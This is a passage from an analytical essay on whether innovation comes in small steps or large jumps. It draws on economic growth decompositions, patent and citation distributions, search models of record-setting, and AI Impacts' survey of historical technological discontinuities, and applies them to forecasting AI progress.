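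No dataset records these events for every firm, so the economists inferred them from changes in employment. A firm that improves its own product usually grows a little. A firm that captures a rival's product gains many jobs at once, and the rival loses them. The economists simulated an economy with all three kinds of innovation and adjusted the rate of each until the simulated firms hired, shrank and closed much as real ones did. If firms had only improved their own products, no simulated firm would have lost more than about a quarter of its workers in five years. In reality, firms that closed or lost at least two thirds of their staff accounted for about 77 per cent of job losses. If firms had only captured each other's products, there would have been too few small changes in employment.

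The best match, in the 2018 version of the paper, attributes most growth in productivity to firms improving what they already sold.

| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Capturing rivals' products | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| New products | 13% | 9% | 5% |

These shares depend heavily on how the economists measure change. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues replaced employment with estimates based on the productivity of manufacturing firms, the share from firms improving their own products in the last decade fell from 73 to 41 per cent. When they kept employment but measured it over one year instead of five, the share rose from 73 to 83 per cent.

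The study is also weaker evidence for small steps than it first appears. In the first decade the average improvement raised a product's quality by 7.5 per cent, which sounds like Hanson's "little things", but the economists did not observe individual improvements. They assumed that all improvements, whoever makes them, follow one Pareto distribution, and chose its tail index so that total growth matched measured growth. The index for that decade was 15.3, which makes the chance that an improvement doubles a product's quality about one in 40,000. Because the economists assumed this distribution, the study cannot show whether a firm's improvements come as many small steps or a few large ones, though it is good evidence on who improves products.

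### Can both sides be right?

In the patent data, the top tenth of inventions earned between 48 and 93 per cent of the returns. Much of the apparent conflict between this finding and Hanson's view comes from counting different things.

Patent studies leave out most small improvements. Suppose patented inventions supply two fifths of the gains from innovation, and unpatented improvements supply the rest. If the top tenth of patents account for 84 per cent of the value of all patents, as in the German survey, they supply only about 34 per cent of the gains from innovation. Nobody knows the real share that comes from patented inventions, but if it is below about 60 per cent, the top tenth of patents supply less than half of the gains.

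A patent's income can also include the value of later refinements. Enos estimated that Standard Oil of Indiana spent about $200,000 on the Burton process and earned about $100 million from it, before paying for plant and equipment. A study of patent income would credit that money to one invention. Yet improvements made after the first plant opened eliminated five sixths of the labour that refiners needed in 1913. In chemicals too, research is only the beginning of innovation, according to the National Academies' *Technology and Economics* (1991).

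Any division of the credit between the Burton process and its later improvements is arbitrary, as it is for a drug that needs several patents. The improvements would have been worth nothing without the original process, which would have remained expensive if no one had improved it.

"Small" is also ambiguous. The top tenth of a million innovations is 100,000, and together they could hold 80 per cent of the value without any one of them holding even 1 per cent. Each would be small to someone studying national growth but a rare big success to someone choosing which projects to fund.

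The two sides do conflict over cases that people have valued individually, such as start-ups and new drugs, where the top tenth earned about half of the returns or more. If the results of AI research projects are distributed in the same way, most of their value doesn't lie in the many small ones. Hanson's evidence doesn't refute this, because studies of factory costs rarely put a value on each improvement. The changes at Du Pont's plants might also have been very uneven in value.

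### Why a nation grows more smoothly than a firm

National productivity changes slowly even though individual firms change quickly. Garcia-Macia and colleagues found that in a typical five years between 2003 and 2013, new and growing American firms added jobs equal to 32.5 per cent of total employment, while shrinking and closing firms cut jobs equal to 30 per cent. Total employment grew by only about 0.5 per cent a year. Annual productivity growth averaged between 1.3 and 2.3 per cent in each of the three decades they studied.

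Averaging explains much of the difference, through the same square-root rule as in a funder's portfolio of projects. Suppose a country has 10,000 equally sized firms, and each firm's productivity growth typically varies by 20 percentage points from year to year, independently of the others. Their average growth then varies by only 0.2 points. An innovation that transforms one firm barely changes the national figure, and another firm's bad year probably cancels it out.

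Averaging works less well when a few firms are very large. If one firm produced a tenth of national output, a 20-point swing in its productivity would move the national figure by 2 points, however many small firms there were. Averaging also doesn't remove shocks that hit every firm at once, such as a recession or a new technology they all adopt.

Averaging also works badly when the changes themselves have such a heavy tail that their variance is infinite. Averaging over 10,000 firms would then reduce the variation only about 22-fold, instead of a hundredfold, if the tail index were 1.5. At an index of 1.1, it would cut the variation by only slightly more than half.

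Computing may be closer to this difficult case than most industries are. Productivity in American information and communication technology grew by 26 per cent a year from 1993 to 2003, compared with about 12 per cent in the decade before and 10 per cent in the decade after. Garcia-Macia and colleagues could match that growth with their usual model only if the improvements had infinite variance. They avoided this by giving every improvement in the sector a minimum size above zero. This is better evidence of their model's limits than of the true tail, but it is a reason for caution about applying estimates from the whole economy to the industry that produces AI.

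If the value of innovations had a tail index of 0.7, as Silverberg and Verspagen estimated for financial returns, and each innovation took effect immediately, national growth would be extremely uneven. It isn't, so at least one of those conditions must be false. Perhaps the tail is thinner than they estimated, or inventors' earnings have a heavier tail than the economy's gains.

Slow adoption is another possible explanation. Enos also collected dates for 35 inventions outside cracking, from the steam engine to the zip fastener, and found an average gap of 13.6 years between the idea and its first commercial use. Spreading through the economy takes longer. An invention that eventually raises national output by 3 per cent, but spreads evenly over thirty years, adds only about 0.1 percentage points to growth each year. The same invention would cause an obvious jump if everyone adopted it within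 a year. Smooth growth is therefore good evidence that big innovations have not affected the whole economy suddenly, but poor evidence that they are rare.

In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson describes ordinary innovation as smooth on the largest scales, because the rare big lumps move the overall curve only slightly. But he thinks improvements in the process of innovating, which he calls meta-innovation, have been very lumpy. There was hardly any meta-innovation through almost all of history, but at least four events each brought a huge amount. So even on his account, a long period of steady growth does not guarantee that the rate will stay the same.

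### How far will the next record beat the last?

Economists often use a search model to estimate how large a jump to expect in a single technology, which can't be inferred from averages across an economy. In this model, each new idea is a random draw, and people use only the best one found so far. Progress happens when a new draw beats the current best.

If the draws are independent and come from a Pareto distribution with tail index alpha, the size of the next jump is easy to work out. The chance that a draw exceeds x is (c/x)^α. Let m be the current record. A new record must exceed m, so the chance that it is at least r times the old one is

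(c / rm)^α ÷ (c / m)^α = r^(−α)

Both c and m cancel, so the ratio of a new record to the old one has a Pareto distribution with the same tail index as the ideas, however good the old record was.

| Tail index | Median gain over old record | Chance of at least doubling it | Chance of at least ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 169% | 62% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 78% | 44% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 26% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
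| 15.3 | 5% | 0.002% | practically none |

The tail index therefore matters a great deal to the AI debate. About one record in sixteen is at least ten times as good as the one before if the index is 1.2, compared with one in a thousand if it is 3. If a single team found the idea behind a new record and kept it secret, its lead over anyone still using the previous best would equal the ratio between the two records.

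Records become rarer as a search goes on. The thousandth draw has a one in a thousand chance of being the best so far. A thousand draws produce about seven records on average, and a million produce only about fourteen. If researchers try the same number of ideas every year, the wait between jumps gets longer, but under a Pareto distribution the jumps do not get smaller.

Steady exponential growth therefore requires more and more searching. Samuel Kortum built a model of this kind in 1997 and argued that the Pareto distribution was essential to it. Suppose the total number of ideas tried in each field grows by 5 per cent a year. Each field then sets a new record about once every twenty years on average. With a Pareto index of 1.2, the records are large and growth averages about 4 per cent a year; with an index of 3, they are smaller and it averages about 1.7 per cent. Across thousands of independent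 fields, national growth is smooth, even though each field goes for years without progress and then jumps.

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that steady growth does not require a Pareto distribution. He treated ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. If each ingredient can be either in or out, N ingredients allow 2^N recipes, so 300 ingredients allow more recipes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones proved that because the number of possible recipes grows so much faster than the number of ingredients, even a thin-tailed distribution can produce exponential growth.

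In a simple case, recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). The best of K recipes then has a quality of about the natural logarithm of K. N ingredients can make 2^N recipes, so the best of them has a quality of about 0.69 × N. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, so does the quality of the best recipe.

The jumps are very different from those in Kortum's model. Under an exponential distribution, a new record beats the old one by 1 unit on average, whatever the old record was. That is a 10 per cent gain when the record stands at 10 and a 1 per cent gain when it stands at 100. Records also arrive more often as the number of recipes grows rapidly. Progress in a mature field would come from frequent, tiny improvements, and a sudden tenfold gain would be almost impossible. Yet the economy could grow at the same steady rate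 as one that depends on rare, enormous jumps, so we can't tell from national growth figures alone which kind we live in.

Several assumptions behind these results don't hold in real research. Draws are not independent, because other people learn from a success where to look. After the Burton process appeared, refiners spent nine years improving it instead of going back to searching at random, while inventors worked on making cracking continuous. Real progress can therefore include many more small steps than the record formula predicts, between jumps that may still be large.

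New ideas also rarely deliver their full value at first, although in a search model people recognise a better idea and use all of it immediately. The first Fluid plants were no more profitable than their rivals, so they would not have counted as a new record for profit in such a model. Technologies also depend on many ideas at once, so a record in one component may do little for the whole until somebody improves the others. And a Pareto distribution cannot hold beyond a physical limit, such as the most petrol that a barrel of oil can yield.

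The hardest practical problem is choosing alpha, which must be the tail index of whatever the record measures, such as speed, cost or playing strength. An index from patent income is unsuitable, because income depends on much besides performance. If income rises with the square of performance, for instance, an index of 1.2 for income means an index of 2.4 for performance, and the chance of a tenfold jump falls from 6.3 to 0.4 per cent.

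## Citation counts as a test of whether AI research is unusual

Patent values and factory costs reveal little about AI research, much of which researchers publish for anyone to use. In his 2018 post, Hanson proposed a test based on citation counts. He assumed that bigger advances attract more citations, so if a few machine-learning papers supplied most of the progress, they should also have an unusually large share of the field's citations. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields. He argued that one huge advance should change our estimates no more than one big earthquake would, but unusual citation data or two big advances in a row could change his mind.

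The test needs a standard for what is usual. Hanson took his from *Science of science*, a review that Santo Fortunato and colleagues had just published in *Science*. The review repeats a finding that *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) had reported ten years earlier.

### One curve for most of science

Raw citation counts vary widely between fields. Radicchi and colleagues compared 14 disciplines, mainly using articles from 1999, and found that papers with 100 citations were about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. They then divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year. By this measure, an aerospace paper with 20 citations (3.5 times its field's average) scored higher than a developmental biology paper with 100 (2.6 times). After this adjustment, all the disciplines fell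 on nearly the same lognormal curve, with a variance (σ²) of 1.3.

That makes sigma 1.14, so the top 10 per cent of papers get 44 per cent of the citations and the top 1 per cent get about 12 per cent. The variances for single disciplines ran from 1.0 to 1.8, which puts the top 10 per cent's share between 39 and 52 per cent, though most of these differences were within the margin of error. If citations measured value, science would roughly fit Hanson's view that the top 10 per cent of innovations supply less than half of the total value.

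Larger samples support the average but also show that fields differ. Albarrán, Crespo and colleagues (2010), in *The Skewness of Science in 219 Sub-Fields and a Number of Aggregates*, studied 3.7 million articles and found that 9 to 10 per cent of them received about 44 per cent of citations, with little variation between subfields. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, pooled papers from 184 fields and ranked them by adjusted citations. If these citations were distributed the same way in every field, about 10 per cent of each field's papers should have been in the overall top tenth. The figure was below 9 or above 11 per cent in 55 fields, while chance alone would produce about 13 such fields. It was 7 per cent in crystallography and 14 per cent in research on paper and wood.

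Uncited papers caused much of this variation. Without them, only 23 of 176 fields were outside the range. In a follow-up, *A Reverse Engineering Approach to the Suppression of Citation Biases*, Radicchi and Castellano (2012) accepted that dividing by the average is not strictly correct, but found it a very good approximation for most fields. Machine learning could therefore differ somewhat from the common curve without being exceptional.

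### Do bigger advances get more citations?

Citations may understate the size of the largest advances, as they seem to for patents, where Silverberg and Verspagen found a tail index of 3 to 5 for citations but only about 0.7 for returns. If research papers are similar, a few machine-learning papers could account for most of the field's value even if the field's citation counts looked ordinary. We can't use patents to estimate how large this effect is for papers, because a patent's earnings also depend on its owner's market power.

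Citation counts probably understate the importance of major work somewhat. A citation counts once, whether the later paper depends entirely on the earlier one or mentions it in passing. Researchers also stop citing an idea once everybody knows it, just as engineers who use calculus do not cite Newton. *The skewness of computer science* (Franceschet, 2009) lists this second bias among several known biases in citation.

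Another bias on his list, the copying of references, can make value look more concentrated than it is. Suppose two papers are equally useful, but by luck one has 40 citations and the other 10. If later authors judged both for themselves, the next 500 citations would split about evenly, giving totals of about 290 and 260. If they instead copied references from papers they had seen, the first paper would appear in four times as many reference lists and could expect four times as many of the new citations. The expected totals would then be 440 and 110, the same four-to-one ratio that began as luck.

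Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, and it can give citation counts a heavy tail even when all papers have equal merit. In a simple model, authors copy a fraction q of their references at random from existing reference lists and pick the rest at random from all papers. A paper's citations then grow roughly as the ratio of the number of papers now to the number when it appeared, raised to the power q. This gives a Pareto tail with an index of 1/q, or 2 if authors copy half of their references. The tail arises because older papers have had longer to accumulate citations, so comparing only papers from the same year removes most of it.

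Researchers disagree about how much cumulative advantage matters in science. According to *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, field experiments support it, but studies of scientists' career records have repeatedly attributed differences in success to the scientists themselves. The paper argues that reinforcement can produce records that seem to reflect lasting differences between people. If so, we cannot tell from citation counts alone whether a paper is much better than others or was just luckier.

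### Size or rank?

Hanson updated his post a few days later with the caveat that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field, not its size. Suppose the best paper is a thousand times as valuable as the typical one in one field, but only three times as valuable in another. If researchers in both fields give most of their citations to the best paper, the two citation curves will be identical, and the test will miss the difference. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness before accepting it.

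The common curve also appears outside research, which makes his caveat more serious. *Science and Facebook* (Néda, Varga and Biró, 2017) found that share counts for Facebook posts follow the same curve as citations, once both are divided by their averages. Radicchi and colleagues mention that votes for candidates in proportional elections fit a similar lognormal, with a variance of about 1.1. The shape may therefore reflect how people distribute their attention, whatever they are choosing between.

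But if only rank mattered, every field should have the same curve, and Waltman and colleagues found lasting differences between fields. Fields with an unusually high proportion of top papers in 1994 tended to have one in 1999 too. They suggest that the gaps between important and unimportant papers may really be larger in some fields. Differences in citing habits could also explain the pattern, so it supports the test only weakly.

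Hanson also suggested comparing the value of patents across topics, which would avoid the problem of rank. The top tenth's share varies little between the four fields in Vigil and Zhang's stock-market figures, but AI is not one of them.

### What an ordinary curve could hide

A field can match the common curve for most of its papers and still have a few with far more citations than the curve predicts. Franceschet collected 9,013 computer science conference papers from 1999, of which about 4,000 had received at least one citation by 2009. The lognormal curve he fitted to them has a sigma of 1.18, close to the usual 1.14. The most-cited paper had 2,707 citations, 7 per cent of the sample's total, compared with roughly 300 on the common curve. The lognormal fitted the whole sample poorly, and he found that the top 3 per cent followed a power law with a tail index of 1.38. *Universality of Citation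 Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* also reports a lognormal over most of the range and a power law for the most-cited papers.

Performance could also jump without unusual citation counts. The paper that completes a set of small insights may be much like the ones before it, as the last layer of Fermi's reactor was, and need not attract more citations.

Citations are an even worse guide to leads, because many competitors have read a highly cited paper, and a lasting lead may depend on work that nobody else has seen. Readers of Hanson's post objected that companies may keep their most important research secret. He replied that people who called recent machine learning lumpy were pointing to published results, so published results were a fair test of the claim. That answers the objection for past research, but it is less reassuring about a future discovery that a company chooses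 not to publish.

### The evidence from computing

Nobody appears to have run Hanson's test on machine learning. The closest evidence comes from computer science as a whole, whose citations had an unusually heavy tail well before the recent boom in AI. Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, fitted power laws to the most-cited articles of 1998 to 2002 in 27 fields, counting five years of citations for each article. Computer science had the lowest tail index, at 1.78. The others ranged from 2.07 in medicine to 3.69 in neuroscience. With an index of 1.78, about one in 60 of the papers in the tail has at least ten times as many citations as the paper at the cut-off. In physics and astronomy, with an index of 2.35, about one in 220 does.

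The computer science figure is less reliable than it looks, because Brzezinski's tests rejected a pure power law for that field. A lognormal and two other distributions fitted better. Not all of computing is unusual, either. Radicchi and Castellano found that the distribution of citations in software engineering had much the same shape as in genetics.

Newer studies cover AI and related fields but measure different things. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) examines 1,046 papers from a Brazilian AI conference, *StatCite* (2026) covers journals in statistics and data science, and *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) looks at ten computing conferences. The table compares their results and Franceschet's with the shares that the common curve would give.

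| Papers | Share of citations found | Share on the common curve |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science journals, 1999 | Top 7%: more than half | 37% |
| Computer science conferences, 1999 | Top 3%: more than half | 23% |
| Brazilian AI conference | Top 1%: 27% | 12% |
| Statistics and data science | Top 20%: about 80% | 62% |
| Ten computing conferences | Top 18–20%: nearly half | About 60% |

The common curve leaves out papers with no citations, which made up 21 per cent of the journal papers and 56 per cent of the conference papers from 1999. Including them raises the expected shares in the first two rows to 42 and 36 per cent, still well short of what Franceschet found. The Brazilian figure combines eleven years of papers, so the older ones have had more time to collect citations. Citations in statistics also look very concentrated, so a high figure is not unique to AI. Citations at the ten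 conferences are less concentrated than the common curve predicts, perhaps because papers that pass the same selective review differ less than papers across a whole field. A researcher could make machine learning look ordinary or extreme by choosing which papers to include.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of a recent change. It uses 7.2 million computer science papers to measure how unequally citations were distributed in each calendar year. The measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper receives them all. Among papers cited at least once that year, the coefficient was about 0.60 until 2017, then rose to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. If the distribution was lognormal, the most-cited tenth of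 these papers received about 46 per cent of citations before the rise and 56 per cent at the peak.

This substantial rise began in the year that researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But AI's share of computer science papers also grew, from 40 to over 55 per cent between 2017 and 2025. Combining fields with different average citation counts makes the total more unequal, so this change in the mix of papers could explain part of the rise. Lu and colleagues give no matching figures for citations in other sciences, and their yearly totals combine papers of all ages, whereas Radicchi and colleagues separated papers by age.

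Within AI, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. They found citations most concentrated in machine learning and least in research on the web and information retrieval. However, their fitted exponents average around 1,200 for machine learning and 900 for web research. These cannot be tail indices, so at most the ordering is useful. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) uses one method to compare fields. In every discipline it examined, citations were more concentrated among papers that used AI than among those that did not. But the papers that used AI were mostly by scientists applying it to their own subjects, not improving it.

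These results count somewhat against Hanson's expectation, especially for the few most-cited papers. They do not show that deep learning made the field unusual, since computer science was already unusual around 2000.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a complete set of machine-learning papers, including those from conferences, and combine the citations to different versions of each one. Li and colleagues warn that OpenAlex, the database they and Lu's team used, counts versions separately and may understate the totals for some highly cited papers. Even so, the 2017 transformer paper has 21,210 citations in their data, more than twice as many as any other machine-learning paper.

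The test should compare papers published in the same year, count their citations over the same number of years, and treat uncited papers the same way in every field. Waltman and colleagues found that fields differ much more when researchers count three years of citations instead of ten, so results for the newest papers would be unreliable. By their method, the ten-year count for papers from 2017 will be complete at the end of 2026.

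Growth in the number of publications is harder to deal with. *Publication boost in Web of Science journals* (2016) found that the tail of computer science citations seemed to get thinner over time in the raw counts, but heavier after adjusting for that growth. The test should therefore compare machine learning with other fields during their periods of rapid growth, and use a separate average for each branch of machine learning.

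Researchers would also need to decide beforehand what counts as unusual. The top tenth's share ranges from 39 to 52 per cent across ordinary disciplines, so 55 per cent in AI would mean little, while 70 per cent would be a serious problem for Hanson. They should also report the share of the top thousandth, because it is only about 2.6 per cent of citations on the common curve, and a much larger share could go unnoticed in the figure for the top tenth.

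## Sudden jumps in the historical record of technology

AI Impacts began collecting historical cases to learn whether technological performance tends to climb steadily or to leap, which is the trend sense of "lumpy". Patents, factory costs and citations don't show this, since they are mainly evidence about the value of innovations. Katja Grace (2015), one of the project's researchers, gave a practical reason for the work when it began. Forecasters often estimate when AI will reach human level from how fast it is improving and how far it has to go, and that method is much less useful if AI could cover the last part of the distance in one step.

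*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which drew on about five years of work, reports ten events that each put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

### How the researchers looked for jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. For each case it pursued, the team needed a measure with historical data, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day. The team had not finished with about fifty of the suggestions when it published. Grace counts 37 trends in the body of her article and 38 in its summary. The project's main page gives 38, from 21 areas of technology.

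The researchers used the average rate of progress between two earlier points rather than fitting a line through all the earlier data. They judged by eye where the current trend had begun and whether it was linear or exponential. After one jump they kept using the old rate, but if a second jump followed, they treated the faster pace as a new trend.

This method turned up 63 events that put a measure at least ten years ahead. Fifteen caused robust jumps, meaning clear departures from an established trend. Ten of those jumps were of more than a century, and five were of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 events were smaller or less clear. Many of those were also more than a century ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier data were too short, sparse or noisy for that to be surprising. Columbus's second voyage, for example, was so much faster than his first that it counts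 as 1,465 years of progress, but AI Impacts attributes this to luck with crossing times, a more experienced crew, and a deliberate attempt to reach the same destination.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
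| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun (German artillery), 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
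| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for conducting without resistance | 140 |

Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involves many judgements. She thinks closer work might well change one or two entries on this list, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

### Nuclear weapons

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. It rose from about 0.5 for gunpowder in the year 800 to nearly 2 by 1942, doubling about every 600 years. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, reached about 4,500. That increase amounts to more than eleven further doublings, which would have taken nearly 7,000 years at the earlier pace.

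The figure of 7,000 years depends on assuming that progress was exponential. If progress was linear, relative effectiveness had been rising by about 0.0012 a year, and the bomb came more than three million years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* still gives a figure of over 3,000 years if the trend is exponential but leaves out early gunpowder. The size of the jump is therefore very uncertain, but it was clearly a break from the earlier trend.

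The jump in 1945 seems to disappear if we measure explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project among the nine bombs built by 1946 raises that figure to $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Cost also leaves out some things generals cared about, since one aircraft could now deliver the force of 20,000 tons of TNT.

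People arguing about AI often bring up nuclear weapons because of the chain reaction, as in Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's reactor. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this comparison mixes up two jumps. The first was in Fermi's reactor, which went from inert to highly reactive as workers added material. The second was in explosive power, and it came mostly from nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones, so a nuclear fuel that needed no chain reaction would have produced a similar jump.

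Spending on nuclear weapons also jumped. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that most physicists didn't think such weapons were plausible until about 1939, and that within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 per cent of a year's national output on them. It would be odd if slow progress, a sudden surge in spending and a huge natural gap in energy had coincided by chance. The essay suggests that the gap may have attracted the money, because there was little point in spending small sums every year on a project that would produce results only at full scale.

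### Crossing the Atlantic

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots. The previous transatlantic speed record, about 26 knots, belonged to passenger liners. Liners had been gaining roughly 0.22 knots a year, and at that rate the extra 80 knots would have taken about 360 years. Subtracting the ten years since the last record leaves a discontinuity of about 350 years.

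Yet aeroplanes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the best liner in 1909. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a crossing required about 1,600 miles. Their speed and range increased for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record. Once they could fly far enough to cross, the record jumped because it reflected all the speed they had gained over those years.

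Other data from the project support this explanation. AI Impacts also examined records for airspeed itself between 1903 and 1976, and found only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. Progress in aeroplanes looks fairly smooth by this measure, even though it appears as a jump of three and a half centuries in the record of Atlantic crossings.

The size of such a jump depends on how far the new technology has overtaken the old one by the time it passes the threshold. In years, it is roughly

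(new technology's speed − old record) ÷ old yearly gain

If aeroplanes had gained the range to cross the ocean when they flew at only 40 knots, they would have been about 60 years ahead of the liners instead of 350. The jump grows for as long as the new technology improves faster than the old one but can't yet do the same job.

A long-range missile shows the same mechanism more clearly. It has no power for most of its flight, so like a thrown ball it can only go far if it starts fast. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest earlier way to deliver a weapon travelled at 288. Because aeroplanes were so much slower, the first missile that could cross the ocean had to be hundreds of years ahead of the trend. Anyone who had been watching rockets get faster could have predicted this. The 500-year jump did not give the Soviet Union a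 lead of similar length. It tested the first such missile in August 1957, and the United States began launching its own, Atlas, the same year.

AI may have thresholds of this kind. A program that needs human help partway through a job may become faster and more accurate for years without completing any more jobs alone, and then complete many.

A threshold also depends on what people want to do, as the first transatlantic telegraph cable shows. The cable took about 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. A ship took over a week, so the cable was much faster for short messages. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable brought no progress for long documents. It also failed after about a month.

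### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of the next largest ship. It was four centuries or only a decade ahead of the trend in ship size, depending on the curve a researcher fits to earlier ships.

There is no long record of the world's largest ships, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the British navy's largest warships instead. This is probably close enough, because the world's largest ship three years before the *Great Eastern* was only slightly bigger than those warships. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight.

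But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially. They fit a hyperbola, a curve that becomes steeper and steeper until it reaches infinity at a definite date. For these ships,

1 ÷ (tonnage)³

falls in nearly a straight line and would reach zero in about 1869. A ship six times larger than the last has a value only 1/216 as large, so the *Great Eastern* was almost at the end of the line. By this reckoning it was about 11 years early, which is as early as any ship could have been in 1858, since the curve predicts ships of every size by 1869.

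The hyperbola describes the earlier warships better. Measured against it, they show no jumps of ten years or more, while the usual method gives ten or eleven such jumps in their cargo capacity alone. But the hyperbola's prediction for 1869 was absurd, and ships came nowhere near it. Comparing the *Great Eastern* with later ships avoids having to choose a curve. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studied the ship independently, found that other ships took 41 years to exceed its length.

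The ship was also a commercial disaster. Its owners had planned to carry passengers to the Far East but never found enough of them, and its holds were apparently never full. Its first American voyage earned $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. The owners sold it in 1864, and it later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable. So one of the largest jumps in the record produced little value, and no competitor rushed to match it. The Paris Gun similarly fired shells about 25 miles high, far higher than any earlier gun, but the shells were small and too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier if anybody had wanted one.

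### How common are jumps?

Large, robust jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. The average trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of one in any given year. Yet these jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of a trend's total progress, and 38 per cent in the trends that had at least one.

An invented example shows how these figures can be consistent. Suppose researchers follow three trends for 300 years each. Two rise by one unit every year. The third does the same except in a single year, when it gains 180 units. One trend in three has a large jump, and there is one jump in 900 years of data, a rate of 0.11 per cent a year. But that jump supplies 180 of the 479 units gained in its trend, or 38 per cent, and the average share from jumps across the three trends is 12.5 per cent. A large jump contains at least a century of progress by definition, so jumps can matter even when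 a trend has very few of them.

The averages depend on how researchers count. When AI Impacts pooled the years from every trend instead of averaging the trends' separate rates, the yearly rate fell to about 0.02 per cent, because a few trends include thousands of early years with hardly any data. Some events also count more than once. The Pyramid of Djoser appears in three measures of height, and the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight in two measures each, so ten events account for 14 jumps. If we count the 21 areas of technology instead of the 38 trends, nine areas, or 43 per cent, had a large, robust jump.

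How the team chose its cases matters more than any of this. It was looking for jumps, got most of its suggestions from people who thought they knew of one, and picked measures that seemed likely to show one. Randomly chosen trends would probably have jumped less often, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short time and could have missed jumps outside that period. Grace still came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed, because the team found many where it had not been looking for them.

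If the chance of a large jump is 0.1 per cent a year, a measure chosen in advance has about a 1 per cent chance of one over the next decade. Among a hundred independent measures, the chance that at least one jumps in that time is about 63 per cent. Even if the true rate is several times lower, someone who follows enough measures of AI should expect to see a jump eventually, and should not treat it as a sign that the whole field has jumped.

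A long-run average may not apply to the present. Most of the jumps came after 1800, which may reflect faster progress or just better records. The rate has not obviously risen since then, and seven of the nine events that caused robust jumps after 1900 had happened by 1960.

### Where jumps occur

Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. The researchers used "feature" for a useful but secondary quality, such as a ship's size, and "performance" for something close to the purpose of the work, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean. They also separated products that people use from technical measures, such as the energy of a particle accelerator. The table includes jumps that were not robust.

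| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years per trend | Jumps of 100+ years per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible explanation. When people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for ways to improve it and usually find many small ones, which leaves few large gains to be made all at once. The Atlantic speed record fits this idea, since it rose in small steps while shipping companies competed for it with their liners, and in bigger steps later, when airlines paid less attention to it. However, features such as size and speed are easier to measure than overall performance, so the researchers may have been better at finding jumps in them. Six trends are also too few to establish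 that performance rarely jumps.

Famous inventions often produced no clear jump in technological progress. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. For patients who took it, it seems to have been little more effective than the previous drug, though it was far less unpleasant. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in output per worker, but the earlier data are poor. American cotton production was growing just as fast before the gin appeared.

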